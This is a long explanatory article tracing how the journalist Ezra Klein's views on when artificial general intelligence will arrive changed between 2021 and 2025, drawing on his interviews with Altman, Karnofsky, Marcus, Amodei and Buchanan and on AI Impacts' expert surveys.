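# Ezra Klein's changing view of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, 2021–2025

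## 2021: interviews with people who expected transformative AI

In 2021 Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host at The New York Times, interviewed people who expected AI to remake the economy, and he told listeners that he had trouble believing some of their predictions. He later changed his mind about how soon very capable AI would arrive, and in March 2025 he said that people who expected human-level AI within two to three years were right.

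Klein came to the subject from political journalism. He co-founded the news site Vox in 2014 and left it for the Times, according to TheWrap's *Vox Co-Founder Ezra Klein Exits to Become NY Times Columnist, Podcast Host*. He worked at the Times throughout this period. He moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018 and tried to spend time regularly with people who work on AI, as he wrote in his March 2023 column "This Changes Everything", which a blog reposted as *Ezra Klein on AI*.

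### Four ways to voice a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task that a human can do. People define it differently, which is partly why their predicted dates differ. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it matches humans at everything. A timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff speed is a separate question of how fast the world changes once AI has a large impact. For example, someone could expect AGI in 2030 but think hospitals and courts will need decades to adapt to it.

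A columnist who mentions a date in public may be forecasting it, endorsing someone else's forecast, reporting it without vouching for it, or supposing it or a whole scenario for argument's sake, and readers easily confuse these. Klein did a little forecasting in March 2021, when he told 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers that do good, that AI might lead to "yawning inequality in 10 or 15 years" or might help a lot of people quickly. In March 2025 he endorsed a date that somebody else had given. He was reporting when he asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, what AI would do in ten years, and broadcast the answer. He was supposing when he said in the same episode that if Altman is right, AI will redistribute power, so quoting that claim without the "if" turns it into a prediction Klein did not make.

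### One candidate among several

At the time of the March 2021 interview, Klein had been producing work for the Times for only a month or so and was still deciding what his column should be about. He worried about "missing the thread of our own era", and told the host, Rob Wiblin, that he didn't know whether to concentrate on AI, CRISPR gene editing, meat grown from cells or antibiotic resistance. He said that AI that could take a lot of jobs was coming, and in some respects had already come, but that he went "back and forth" on AI in general. He was surer that over the next 10 or 15 years AI would matter more than marginal changes in taxation, which got far more attention in Washington.

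He also thought journalists gave existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity) too much coverage compared with what AI might do over the next 20 years. He put this down to the appeal of a story that reads like the news items that come before a Terminator film.

Two other remarks in that interview probably explain why he gave no arrival date for AGI in 2021. First, he distrusted numbers attached to things nobody can measure, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's published table of best guesses at the odds of various catastrophes. Klein saw some discipline in the exercise, but he thought a figure like 1 in 30 sounds much more convincing to readers than "a low but real chance", even though the evidence behind both is the same. Second, while discussing Covid, he said that journalism is set up to get 19 out of 20 things right and fails when all the experts are wrong together. Some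 people, he said, are good at getting a few very unusual things right but get much else wrong. He did not know what a reporter should do with such people, and AGI forecasters are sources of this kind.

Klein also heard from sceptics. On 30 March he interviewed the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, and the blog post *Ted Chiang's interesting thoughts about AI* (2021) has an extract. Klein asked when a computer program would be responsible for its own actions, and Chiang said that was a very long way off. Klein described Chiang's views differently in later interviews. In June he told Altman that Chiang thought we might invent AGI but should not, and in October he told Karnofsky that Chiang doubted we would ever create a sentient AI. Both times he also attributed to Chiang the moral point that long before people built a sentient machine that could kill them, they would build one that they could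 make suffer.

In March Klein had not yet read *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian's book on machine learning and human values, though everybody he trusted had recommended it. By June he was calling it the best book he had read on the key technical and moral questions of AI. CHAI, an AI safety research centre, quotes him saying so in *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021). Christian was his guest on 4 June, and Klein presented the episode as the start of a project, with a few more on the theme in the coming months.

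In his introduction to that episode, Klein said that AI is "not a far-off thing" and was moving very fast, but he was talking about software already in use, not predicting that AGI would arrive soon. The full passage, which Pam (2021) posted in *Transcript*, shows that he had just defined his subject broadly, as machines that can learn and act more autonomously. His examples were the advertisements that Facebook shows people and the setting of bail after an arrest. He added that the business models and political economy of AI are often left out of the conversation, and he returned to that point in his next AI interview.

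### Altman's ten years

The Altman episode came out the same month. Altman had written an essay called "Moore's Law for Everything", named after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He argued that AI would make nearly everything cheaper by driving the price of a lot of labour to almost nothing.

Klein first asked about OpenAI's system at the time, GPT-3, a large language model (a system trained to predict text). If it only predicts, he asked, how is that intelligence? Altman answered, roughly, that a smart agent has to understand what is going on, think of new things and act towards goals, and that learning to predict what happens next is one way to make sense of the world. He said researchers already had an algorithm that learns and a kind of network that can store what it learns, which he called the biggest miracle the field needed. The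 remaining work, he said, was to apply this to larger systems with more computing power, and he saw "no obvious upper limit" to that.

Klein was not satisfied. What he saw looked to him like mimicry, in which a person asks for something similar to an existing thing, and he could not tell from outside how flexibly these systems would understand what a person wanted. Altman asked whether he had tried the newest model, which followed instructions, and Klein wasn't sure. He was weighing very large claims about the technology after using it very little, and he more or less said so.

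Klein then asked what AI would be able to do in 20 years. Altman found that too hard to predict and answered for ten years instead. By about 2031, he said, chatbots would work as experts in any domain. A user could ask for and get a contract, a diagnosis, a flight booking, a film or help with a computer program. He summed this up as most repetitive human work and some creative work.

Altman argued from a trend: models were growing perhaps tenfold a year in size "and the associated capabilities", and one should assume that an exponential curve will continue. The argument was weakest in linking capability to size. Size is easy to measure, but people disagreed about how much ability each tenfold increase added. Altman acknowledged that the field would hit limits and that nobody knew where. He compared the moment to the weeks before Covid took hold, when people in San Francisco were still out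 enjoying themselves. Klein recalled emailing his whole family to tell them to get to the grocery store, and he returned to that memory in the 2023 column.

Altman did not give a date for AGI. When Klein asked whether self-directed systems would be colonising the universe in 30 years, Altman said that timelines are really hard and that it hardly mattered whether the answer was 10, 30 or 100 years.

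In the introduction, Klein said "I assign a real possibility that he is right", and added "at least to some degree". He later told Altman that there was a probability that all this was true, but that he could not quite assess it. He thought the probability was significant for the economic side, but didn't know about space colonisation or the time frame.

Klein usually doubted that employment would collapse in the near term, but over the previous couple of years he had "become friendlier" to the idea that machine learning would destroy a lot of jobs quickly. Earlier technologies spread slowly and did not reach every trade at once, but he thought a system that can do many kinds of work might not follow that pattern. Yet he also expected a lag between what AI could do and what people would let it do. People consult lawyers partly because they need answers and partly because they might get sued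 if they don't ask, and better software does not remove that legal risk until courts and regulators change the rules. The first point suggests a faster takeoff and the second a slower one, and Klein did not reconcile them.

Klein was firmest about political power. Altman wanted to tax companies and land and give every citizen a share of the proceeds as an owner. Klein replied that, by Altman's own account, AI would make the owners of capital and land more powerful, so they would be better able to block a tax on them. "Policy reflects power," he said. "It doesn't precede it." He thought the politics would have to come before the technology, and he saw no sign of that. As he heard it, policymakers in Washington were discussing algorithmic bias, competition with China and, to a lesser extent, subsidised computing for academics, but not what to do if society began to change very fast.

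### Karnofsky's loop

Holden Karnofsky made a bigger claim, arguing on his blog that this could be the most important century in human history. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, and was by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which makes riskier grants. Klein had him on the show on 5 October, and The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021) includes their exchange on economic growth, on which Karnofsky's argument depends.

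Karnofsky's argument begins with a feedback loop taken from standard growth models. More resources, such as food, allow more people to live. More people have more ideas, which lead to innovations that produce more resources. Each turn of the loop starts with more people than the last, so the growth rate itself rises. In a toy version, output Y has a percentage growth rate proportional to Y, so that dY/dt = aY². Going from Y to 2Y then takes a time of 1/(2aY), and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. No real economy can do that, so some limit outside the equation must eventually slow growth.

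Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely that a loop of this kind had operated in parts of the past. For most of that time it did not make people much richer, because the extra resources supported a larger population. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when greater wealth stopped leading families to have more children (Klein added that wealthier families have fewer), a change economists call the demographic transition. Growth continued, but over the past century much of it came from more education and from moving resources to better uses, both of which have limits. If ideas also get harder to find, the default is stagnation.

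AI could replace the missing link. If an AI system could advance science and technology as well as a human can (Karnofsky stressed that it need not be better), resources would buy computers, the computers would run more such systems, and the systems would produce ideas that lead to more resources. The loop would work again without people having more children. This is broader than recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, because the loop runs through the whole economy. Karnofsky acknowledged that the AI of 2021 was nowhere near this. It could win at chess and transcribe audio, but it was not inventing technologies on its own.

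Karnofsky answered listeners who found all this too strange by arguing that ordinary growth is strange too. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would multiply by about 10^86, which he said is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy, so the steady growth that feels normal cannot last that long. That is a fair reason not to dismiss his conclusion for its oddness, but it gives no reason to expect the change soon. For timing he relied on a separate judgement that AI of the right kind was more likely than not to arrive this century. He called the whole thesis a serious possibility and said he did not know it to be true.

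Klein challenged the loop, pointing out that it depends partly on resources, which growth often uses up. Growth had already endangered the climate and driven other species to extinction. He also pointed to physical bottlenecks. Better analysis might suggest better drugs, but they still have to be tested on people, and the trials slow everything down. Houses require wood, and somebody has to build the cars. A surge in measured growth needs things that people actually consume, and he said, "It's not all going to be digital t-shirts in the metaverse."

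Karnofsky had decent replies to some of this. He said that AI systems need metal, electricity and cooling, which are all abundant in space, and that enough minds working on solar power could make clean energy very cheap. He partly conceded the point about medicine, saying that trials might always take years but that researchers could bring a very large number of candidate drugs to trial at once. His most general reply was that even if nobody could turn the new wealth into better human lives, a growing population of AIs spreading out from Earth would still be enormously consequential, and in that case it would be bad news. That is a reason to think the stakes are high, but it leaves Klein's doubt about growth in ordinary living standards mostly unanswered.

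A drug trial that takes five years is good evidence about takeoff speed, but not about when an AI could design the drug. Klein did ask what would be left of Karnofsky's vision if researchers hit a limit and this kind of AI proved impossible. Karnofsky answered that the future would be much more normal, and would probably bring stagnation. Klein did not press him on why transformative AI was likely to arrive this century.

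Klein pressed much harder on whether anyone should want transformative AI. "Should we maybe just not?" he asked. He said that rich countries could have paid to vaccinate people in poorer ones that year but were not going to, and that people who treat animals as they do would probably not treat digital minds well. He thought change on this scale might be more than people can manage decently, and if so, they should fear it as more likely to lead to a dystopia than a utopia. Karnofsky said he would also prefer to go slowly, but the economic incentives were very strong and he did not think it realistic for the whole world to stop.

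In the introduction, Klein said he didn't know whether Karnofsky was right about the wilder predictions, and added, "On some level, I have a lot of trouble believing it." He still thought it good to widen the range of predictions one is willing to consider.

### How far "speculative" is fair

Introducing Karnofsky in 2021, Klein divided effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, into two camps. Some fund malaria nets, which researchers have tested in randomised trials. Others worry about "much more speculative threats, like, say, killer artificial intelligence". Klein was sorting causes by the kind of evidence behind them, and extinction by AI was speculative in that sense because nobody had run a trial on it.

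The summary is wrong about the economic effects. In July 2021, the blog post *The A.I. Revolution, Trillionaires and the Future of Political Power* reproduced the published description of the Altman episode, which includes the line "Some of it is speculative, of course, but some of it isn't." The non-speculative part was the shift of power and wealth, which was already under way. Klein also spent much of the interview on who will own the technology and whether anyone will be able to tax the owners, which he would not have done if he thought the technology was fantasy.

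Klein did not grow more doubtful between June and October either. In June he saw a "real possibility" in Altman's picture of cheap machine labour, and in October he had trouble believing predictions that included digital people and a civilisation spread across the galaxy. The two views are compatible. He gave no year for either, and both rested on conversations with men who had committed their careers or their grant money to the idea. The Ezra Klein Show's *Best Of* (2022) reran the Altman interview that December, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In the new description, the show called Altman's questions more salient than before, but still introduced his forecast of vast wealth and lost jobs with the words "if he is right".

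## 2023 and 2024: published arguments, a survey and the pace of improvement

On 6 January 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Klein published *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution*, an interview with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Marcus thinks that artificial intelligence is possible but that companies are taking the wrong approach to it.

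MindBlog's *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (2023) has extracts from the transcript. Marcus called the system behind ChatGPT the "king of pastiche", because it joins up pieces of text and swaps in similar ones without fully understanding what connects them. Klein wondered whether people are so different. If someone asked him about the Buddhist concept of emptiness, which he doesn't really understand, he would also recast things he had read and heard. Marcus replied that people also have an internal model of the world, and that he was building and updating a model of Klein as they talked.

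Marcus said that language models had become more fluent as they grew but had made much less progress on truthfulness, and that no law of nature makes a network more humanlike as it gets larger. If he was right, Altman's 2021 argument to Klein that larger systems would keep getting more capable was flawed.

Klein cited the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit", which distinguishes liars, who know the truth and steer away from it, from bullshitters, who have no relationship to it. Klein feared that ChatGPT would drive the cost of producing bullshit to zero while accurate information stayed as expensive as before. This worry did not depend on a forecast of AGI, since models that stayed fluent but never became reliable, as Marcus expected, would make the problem worse.

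### The sources of "This Changes Everything"

Two months later, on 12 March, Klein published the column "This Changes Everything", which did not mention AGI. He said he was using "artificial intelligence" loosely, to describe a world full of programs like ChatGPT that feel intelligent to people and shape much of their lives.

Klein's own claim about time was that it has typically been possible to look 10 or 20 years ahead and expect something like the present, but "I don't think it is now." The historical part is shaky, since few people in 1930 foresaw the world of 1950. The part about the present is an unconditional prediction about how well anyone can foresee the future. It would hold if AGI arrived in 2028, and it could also hold if AGI never arrived but lesser systems brought enough change. Klein also said, without qualification, that what was coming would make existing systems "look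 like toys".

Klein opened with a 2018 remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI was more profound than electricity or fire. Pichai was talking about AI's importance and gave no date. Klein asked readers to suppose for a few minutes that Pichai was right.

Of the people Klein quoted, Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, sounds most like he is giving a timeline. Christiano thought that people wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a "large impact on the world" to leaving an "unrecognizably transformed world". He thought this was more likely to take "years than decades", with a real chance of months. This is a claim about takeoff speed, so he could be right whether AI first has a large impact in 2025 or in 2060. Klein quoted him accurately, but right after a remark about how fast AI was improving, so a hurried reader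 could easily mistake the quotation for a prediction of when AGI would arrive.

Christiano's 2022 post, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, makes the distinction clearer. It lists 19 points of agreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who is very pessimistic about humanity surviving advanced AI. In the eighth, Christiano worried that a fast transition would leave little time for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He reasoned partly that, at existing rates of progress, not much time separates weak systems from very strong ones, so AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He was vaguer about arrival, saying only that catastrophically risky systems "could plausibly exist soon". He also disagreed with Yudkowsky about sudden self-improvement, expecting AI to get better at AI research gradually.

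Klein drew on Meghan O'Gieblyn's book *God, Human, Animal, Machine* for a point about the opacity of neural networks. She wrote that a printout of everything a network does between input and output would run to billions of arithmetic operations, and that nobody could understand it as an explanation. This gives some support to Klein's view that the future is hard to foresee, because people who cannot explain one model's behaviour will struggle to predict the next model's, but it is not evidence that AGI will arrive soon.

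Klein borrowed a joke about slowing down AI from Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher. She wrote that people may be arrogant enough to think they can build a god-machine, but they "aren't delusional" enough to think they could coordinate to stop. Grace was mocking that attitude, and Klein used the joke to argue that companies and countries were treating the race as inevitable and then citing that as a reason to speed up.

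Klein's own conversations in the Bay Area probably added more to his sense of urgency than anything he quoted. He wrote that the people building AI live with "an altered sense of time and consequence" and often cannot believe the pace themselves. When he asked them why they did the work if they thought calamity so possible, many said, after a few pushes, that they felt a responsibility to bring this new intelligence into the world. They had first-hand knowledge of unreleased work, but like Altman, they had staked their careers on it.

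Klein admitted that "These people are nuts" had often been his response to AI developers, and he compared them with cryptocurrency enthusiasts, whose wildest claims "were believed most fervently by those closest to the code". He rejected the comparison because crypto enthusiasts described an unlikely future and were still looking for a use in the present, while AI was already doing things. DeepMind's system had predicted the structures of tens of thousands of proteins, and a woman in San Diego had left her boyfriend after two months with a chatbot companion. This is a good answer to the charge that AI is empty hype, but a weaker one to someone who accepts that the present systems are useful and doubts that they will keep improving at the same rate. Klein conceded that "Perhaps the developers will hit a wall they do not expect", but asked what would happen if they didn't.

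### The survey and the date Klein left out

The only number in the column that came from a large group of experts was a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Klein did not name the survey, which was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Grace ran it with Ben Weinstein-Raun. They contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) responded, some only in part.

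A random subset of these people estimated the probability of human extinction, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10 per cent. Another subset estimated the probability of the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5 per cent. One person could not consistently give both answers, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause that outcome. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy might come from noise between the two groups, or from the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) summarised the two results as a range of 5 to 10 per cent, whereas Klein gave only the 10 per cent figure.

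The researchers had asked separately when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which they defined as the point where "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the averaged probability reached one half. That year was 2059, so the respondents as a group thought human-level AI was about as likely to arrive after 2059 as before it. Klein told his readers that these AI researchers saw a one in ten chance of disaster, but he did not mention their 2059 estimate.

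The date depends on how the question is asked, though. Grace reported an aggregate of 29 years from people who named a year for a given probability, and 46 years from people who gave probabilities for given years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answer much more. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 2022 results with those of the next survey, which they ran in October 2023, seven months after the column.

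| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance that machines beat humans at every task | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines beat humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

(The first write-up of the 2022 survey gave 2059 where the later paper has 2060.) The main date moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The gap of about 70 years between the dates for tasks and occupations is strange, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues said they could not explain it.

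In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander checked the 2022 panel's forecasts for specific milestones and found some that were too late. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and his judges ruled that it met five milestones the researchers had put four to ten years away. The researchers also expected AI to reach championship level at poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019. These errors are a reason to think 2059 was too late as well, but they don't show by how much. Klein's column would have been stronger if he had printed the date and explained why he distrusted it.

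Critics have also asked who answers such surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to one. She told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that those who reply may be more junior or keener to have their voices heard. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that the invitation to the 2023 survey did not mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or something similar, 5 per cent, as everyone else. The figure is therefore unlikely to be the result of more worried people choosing to respond, though it may still be a poor forecast, and Grace called such answers rough estimates.

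Another result from the survey would have been more useful to Klein than the 10 per cent figure. The researchers asked how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, once machines could do every task. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. This bears directly on Christiano's claim, although he counts from an earlier point, and it suggests that most of the field expected a slower takeoff than he did.

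### GPT-4, and waiting for the next model

OpenAI released GPT-4 two days after the column appeared. On 19 March Klein released a New York Times monologue, *My View on A.I.*, and wrote in its introduction that the new model's capabilities were "stunning, and in some cases, chilling". He had come to believe that "we're in a potentially brief interregnum" before change became far faster than is safe for society. This goes a little further than the column, where he had left more room for the possibility that progress might stall. The claim is still about pace, and "potentially" leaves the length of the interregnum open.

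Klein's evidence for the pace of improvement that week was exam results. According to the notes for *Freaked Out?*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show in which he interviewed the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. On the law school admission test, the score rose from the 40th percentile to the 88th, and on a sommelier theory test from about the 46th to the 77th. These were large gains, but percentiles can exaggerate progress because many human candidates score close together, so a modest rise in marks overtakes a lot of them. Comparing only two models also gives limited evidence of a trend.

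Klein was much less excited about AI's effect on the economy. On 7 April he answered listeners' questions in The New York Times' *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023). He doubted that AI would make productivity soar, had mixed feelings about calls to pause development, and worried less about rogue AI than about the incentives of the companies and countries building it. He had raised similar doubts about growth with Karnofsky in 2021, and a technology can make the world strange without making it much richer, so his answers don't show that he had backed down from his column of four weeks earlier.

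Later that year he returned to 80,000 Hours, where Rob Wiblin asked him about ways to regulate AI, including having outside auditors test models before release. Klein liked the idea but doubted that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them. He thought auditors could learn the job if models improved at a moderate pace, but would always be behind if they improved very quickly. He did not know which to expect. "I want to see if the next jump is big," he said, naming GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. He was "not totally convinced yet" that it would be, at least for large language models.

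This hedge is more useful than the one in the column because he names something that could change his mind. He also told 80,000 Hours that he did not trust his own views on takeoff rates, though he generally thought modest ones more likely. He thought governments could do almost nothing but "hope for the best" if AI took off almost vertically, so he concentrated on the slower case, in which building public institutions could still help. That is a sensible way to choose a policy, but it can make the slower case seem more probable than the evidence warrants.

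He also had an idea for slowing AI development. He thought Congress would never order companies to stop on the grounds that AI might kill everybody, but it might require them to explain how a model works before releasing it. Nobody could yet do that, because of the opacity O'Gieblyn described, so the rule would delay them in practice.

### Amodei's dates

Klein discussed much shorter timelines on 12 April 2024, in the *Ezra Klein Show* episode *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at its rival OpenAI. In his introduction, Klein said that Amodei expected systems like those in science fiction in "two to five years", and that people building AI often answer "when?" with "I don't know — two years". Klein was reporting other people's estimates. He asked whether Amodei was right and what would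 follow if he was, and spent most of the interview on the second question. A blog has posted the transcript as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*.

Amodei's confidence came from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Klein insisted that "they're not laws", only observations covering a few years. He then explained exponential growth with the example of a single Covid case doubling every three days, which leads to about 1,000 cases after 30 days, a million after 60 and a billion after 90. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison leaves unclear what is growing in AI. The clearest exponential growth in the interview was in the cost of training. Amodei said that current models cost around $100 million to train, that those in training were closer to $1 billion, and that he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. As with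 Altman's forecast in 2021, the inference that larger models would be more capable was a judgement, and Amodei said his only evidence was that the trend had held so far.

Amodei was more specific about agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of just answering. Klein's example was planning a dragon-themed birthday party for his son, from choosing a venue to sending invitations. Amodei said such jobs can involve 20 or 30 steps, and errors compound. If nothing corrects its mistakes, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 30-step task correctly about 74 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent a step, that rises to about 97 per cent. So a small gain in reliability can turn a useless agent into a useful one. Amodei guessed that useful agents would take one to four more generations of models, or 3 to 24 months.

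Klein pointed out that code, unlike a child's party, gives quick feedback because it either runs or it doesn't. Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance substantially faster, but said the difference was between one or two years and three or four. Klein also repeated his 2021 objection about drug trials, asking how AI would find more human subjects. Amodei suggested that AI might help recruit patients or simulate trials, but said he was no expert.

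Amodei would not give a date for AGI. He said he had used the term ten years earlier, but it was now too imprecise, as "Chicago" is for a driver who has reached the city and needs a street. He instead gave dates for Anthropic's AI safety levels, which set the precautions a model requires according to how dangerous it is. Level 3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of biological weapons compared with a Google search, or that could do serious damage in cyberattacks. Amodei said Level 3 "could easily happen this year or next year".

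"Oh, Jesus Christ," said Klein.

Amodei put level 4 anywhere from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic had not finished defining it, but he had in mind models that could greatly strengthen a state's military capabilities, or that were close to being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. "So that is fast," Klein said. He did not dispute the dates, but he asked whether governments would act before a disaster forced them to. He doubted that companies would hand over control just when their models were worth the most.

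Near the end, Klein talked about his children, who were two and five. When he was reporting on AI, he lay in bed wondering what world to prepare them for, even if there was only "some chance" that Amodei was right, "and I do believe there's some chance". Amodei advised getting children familiar with the technology and teaching them to adapt, but said he wished he had better answers. Klein laughed and agreed that this was not a good answer. He described his own belief in much the same terms as in 2021, when he had seen a "real possibility" that Altman was right about a world ten years away, but the dates in question were now much closer.

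## March 2025: private warnings from AI companies and government

On 12 January 2025, eight days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Klein published a Times column called "Now Is the Time of Monsters". He listed maturing AI, Trump's return, a warming planet and falling birth rates as signs that much of what people had taken for granted for 50 years was breaking down. For years he had found no place for AI in his own working day. He wanted insight, and he compared AI to an intern who needed supervising. By January the models had improved enough that he used them much as he used search engines.

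Klein's evidence of progress was mostly test scores. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles used to compare how well people and machines handle unfamiliar problems. No model had scored above 5 per cent by mid-2024, but by the end of the year the most powerful version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 88 per cent. Klein also wrote that o3 coded better than all but the most celebrated human programmers. He probably based this on programming contests, which would make the claim too strong, because contest problems are short and have exact rules.

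Klein reported that engineers at AI companies believed they were getting closer to general intelligence, but he did not say he agreed. He did say that AI safety researchers seemed to have been "largely right about the shape of what has come so far", a judgement on their past forecasts. Seven weeks later, he endorsed a date for the arrival of general intelligence.

### "And I think they're right"

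On 4 March Klein released "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had been the top AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House. Klein began by saying that for a couple of months, people from AI companies and from government had all been telling him that they now expected AGI in two to three years, during Trump's second term, instead of the five to 15 years they had long expected. He said he thought they were right.

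When Klein said "I think they're right" in the episode's opening, he went further than he had before, when he allowed only that Altman and Amodei might be right. He presumably meant better than even odds, but he gave no probability, so a listener could not tell whether he meant 55 per cent or 95. He was more cautious in the published description of the episode, New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. There he wrote that AGI was arriving "in just a couple of years", but attributed the forecast to others by adding, "That's what people tell me".

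Klein's forecast is also a little unclear about what counts as AGI. The description defines it as a system that can "beat humans at almost any cognitive task", while Buchanan's definition in the interview required only that the system be able to do almost any such task. Klein also wrote of AGI "or something like it", which is looser still. He had a decent reason, since a government also needs to prepare for systems that fall just short of AGI, but the looser wording makes his forecast harder to prove wrong.

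Klein hedged much more about the consequences of AGI than about when it would arrive. He said nobody knew how labour markets would respond, which country would reach AGI first or what it would mean for war. He saw only "a good chance" that people would look back on AI as the thing that mattered in this era.

### What the informants' agreement was worth

Buchanan did not work for an AI company, so he had less to gain than most from exciting people about AI. He was the only informant Klein interviewed on the show, and his forecast was somewhat weaker than the one Klein had just endorsed. He doubted that anyone would build a system that fully met the definition of AGI within about four years, though he expected something close to it. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, a post by a former colleague of Klein's in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Buchanan thought transformative AI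 would probably arrive before the end of the decade, which could be after Trump leaves office.

The others were people in AI labs, researchers who follow the labs' work, and former White House officials. They had different employers, but the researchers and officials presumably learned much of what they knew from the labs, and everyone was looking at the same few models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. If n forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. For example, 20 informants with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to about two independent ones, though nobody has measured the correlation among Klein's informants. The sample was also skewed because many of these people called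 Klein to convey urgency, and people who thought AGI was 20 years away had no urgent reason to call.

But AI companies had wanted investors' money even when their staff were saying five to 15 years, so incentives do not easily explain why the dates moved. One thing that had changed was how models were trained. In 2024 OpenAI began to get strong results by rewarding models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The models learned to work through long chains of reasoning, which led to o1 and then o3. The insiders had seen real progress, but they had to guess how well it would carry over to work that a computer cannot check.

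Klein's callers were telling him much the same as some of their bosses were saying in public. Time reported in January that Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during Trump's presidency, though he called AGI "a very sloppy term". A month earlier Altman had said that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). OpenAI also had a financial interest in the term, because Microsoft, its largest backer, would lose access to its models once OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies had reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

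Amodei refused to say when AGI would arrive when he appeared on Klein's show in 2024. In January 2025 he told CNBC that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would come in two or three years (Browne 2025, *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*). In February Anthropic wrote that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. In March it told the White House to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027.

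Other company leaders disagreed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 17 March that AGI would emerge in five to ten years, though in January he had said three to five. Burleigh (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years*, also quoted Robin Li of the Chinese company Baidu, who had said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, said the uncertainty was too high for categorical statements. Hassabis had much the same incentives as Altman and Amodei and first-hand knowledge of equally advanced work, yet his March estimate was two or three times as long as theirs. Klein had endorsed the view of one part of the industry. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers had put the chance of machines beating people at every task by 2027 at only 10 per cent.

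Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had already predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. A later scorecard, *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this mostly false.

### What Klein would do about it

Three days after the episode came out, Klein recorded an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025). Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for AGI and suggested layoffs as an early step. Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was firing federal workers at the time, and some people defended the firings as preparation for AGI.

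Klein did not accept the argument. He wanted to see "a little bit of what this AI looks like" before the government carried out mass firings to make room for it. He said that in most cases AI was not yet flexible enough for the government's core systems. He did not want to fire people and hope that Altman's idea of billion-dollar companies with a handful of staff would work at the Social Security Administration in 2027.

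Klein himself was "pretty convinced" that within five to ten years AI tools, some of them narrow systems and not AGI, would be proposing drug molecules with a much better chance of getting through trials. He argued that the government would then need more capacity in some places, because somebody has to find the rats, monkeys and people to test the drugs on. He had raised the same bottleneck in 2021, when he was arguing with Karnofsky about growth rather than government staffing.

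Cowen then described a foreign aid agency with 350 employees plus AGI. Klein said he could imagine that, and worked through it by supposing that "in 2028, we have something we're willing to call AGI". He was filling in the details of Cowen's scenario rather than making a second forecast. The word "willing" suggests that he thought people would partly choose when to apply the label. Even in that scenario, he said, vaccines have to go into people's arms, and "The AGI is not going to do that."

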